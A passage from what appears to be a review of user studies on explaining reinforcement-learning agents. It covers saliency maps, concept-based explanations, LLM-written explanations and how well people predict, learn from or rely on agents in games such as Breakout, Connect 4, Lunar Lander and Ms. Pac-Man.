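4. Repeat this across the whole image and color the patches with high scores.

A bright patch on a saliency map means that blurring that part of the image changes the network's output. It doesn't show what the network detects there or how this affects its choice, and people tend to make their own assumptions about both. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

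Atrey and colleagues then tested some natural interpretations of saliency maps by editing the games. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. One agent's map was bright around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. But when the researchers moved the wall sideways, the brightness around the gap changed, so it depended on where the gap was. In *Amidar*, a maze game, the map was bright over the displayed score. When the researchers altered the score in four ways, the maps stayed much the same but the agent's performance dropped by different amounts, so similar maps can go with quite different behavior. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

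In the Sokoban-switch study, the bright area of the saliency map always included the switch, but players couldn't tell from this whether the switch had to be on or off, or whether they should avoid it. The researchers had told them that an AI agent would focus on these areas, so the saliency-map group received a hint, while the other group received the rule it needed. Sreedharan and colleagues chose saliency maps because they knew of no other method that could explain this failure without extra knowledge about the task. Comparing the rule with a short hint written by a person would have been a harder test. A third group with no explanation would have shown whether the maps helped people or slowed them down.

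### Learning from a trained agent

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) included a control group, unlike the study of grandmasters and AlphaZero, and used agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its software matches each move to an explanation built from expert-defined concepts, such as a *Connect 4* move taking the center and making three in a row. These concepts describe what a move does for the player's goal, not what it requires. Participants played three scored games, then played against or watched a trained agent, with or without explanations, and then played three more scored games.

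A *Connect 4* study divided 75 people into five groups. Those who saw the software's concept explanations improved significantly more than those who saw no information, only the agent's move, or the move with its estimated value. They improved about as much as people who saw explanations matched to the moves by the experts' rules, although the software picked the wrong explanation about 14 percent of the time.

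In a *Lunar Lander* study with 105 people in seven groups, the agent acted many times per second, often for the same reasons. People given full concept explanations did not improve significantly more than the control group. People did so only when the software both left out less urgent concepts and combined repetitive steps into a single instruction. This result supports the decision to report one missing precondition instead of all of them, although neither study tested that directly.

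The scoring favored the concept explanations. Das and colleagues scored players with the reward functions they used to train the agents, and the *Connect 4* reward function gave points for the concepts the explanations taught. A player who learned to take the center would score higher even without winning more games.

### Well-rated explanations that taught nothing

*LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of a learned symbolic program instead of a reinforcement learning agent. The program finds a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. Language models explained the program in plain English, and other language models judged the explanations. In two earlier tasks, the judges preferred such explanations to handwritten templates,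 even though the templates had helped people learn in previous studies.

The researchers then recruited 150 people and analyzed the results of 144. Of these, 40 learned from practice and feedback alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by an expert. Afterward, everyone solved problems about circuits, water pipes and searching a sorted list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these three topics (*p* = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

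Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those who read the expert's explanations did better on circuits than either of the other groups. The researchers chose this subgroup after the main tests had found nothing, so this result is only a lead for further research. Ai and colleagues suspect that the thorough explanations from the language models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, overloaded people, which would fit the results for *Lunar Lander*. Newer models may write better explanations, but high ratings from another model wouldn't establish that.

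### Predicting what an agent can or will do

In their study of capability descriptions, Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people online and taught them the rules of the Zelda-like game. Half read what each keystroke does, and the other half read six learned capabilities, such as defeating the monster. Everyone then answered the same five questions. For each one, they saw two pictures of the game and chose which of several sequences would lead from the first to the second.

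The capability group answered all five questions significantly faster and got more of them right. The analysis covered 43 people from this group and 41 from the keystroke group, which means 24 were excluded, although the paper reports 23. People also understood the capability descriptions. All 43 picked the best of eight summaries for four of the six capabilities. For picking up the key, 84 percent chose correctly, and the rest thought the description meant breaking the key.

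The capability group's speed advantage comes partly from the format of the questions. An answer written in keystrokes could contain more than a dozen key presses, and a single capability replaces several of them, so the capability group had less to read and trace. The questions also asked what the hero *could* do, which a person could answer without knowing anything about how a particular agent chooses.

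Towers and colleagues came closer to testing whether people understand a particular agent. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

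| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but the video was nearly twice as useful. When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24 percent of those were right.

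The study did not include learned preconditions, but they would probably fail this test because all four agents play by the same rules. Cost explanations might do better because the agents' rewards differ.

### Relying on an agent correctly

None of these studies of symbolic explanations measured whether people know when to follow an agent. The nearest evidence comes from a survey of 31 students by Greydanus and colleagues, and it favors saliency maps. The students watched two agents play *Breakout* about equally well. One had learned to copy an expert's moves from hint pixels that the researchers had added at the top of the screen, and it would have failed without them. Eleven students picked the other agent as more robust before seeing saliency maps, and 18 did afterward. The maps suited this question because the flaw was in one visible place. Everyone also saw the videos in the same order,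 so some students may have changed their minds simply from watching again.

Trust is easier to measure than correct reliance, but more trust isn't always better. Singh and colleagues designed a study to test, among other things, whether their generated pictures increase trust in an agent that has just failed, though such an agent may not deserve more trust. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more relevant task, in which 29 people predicted an agent's next move and tried to spot false statements in the explanations.

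In Sreedharan and colleagues' experiments on explanations that use learned preconditions and cost bounds, the agent and its explanations were always right, so a person who believed everything would never have made a mistake. A test of reliance would need cases where the agent or the explanation is wrong. Researchers could add foils that beat the agent's plan and explanations with a false precondition, then count how often people accept a bad plan or reject a good one. They could also show people the confidence in each explanation and check whether they are more careful when it is 0.51 than when it is 0.99.
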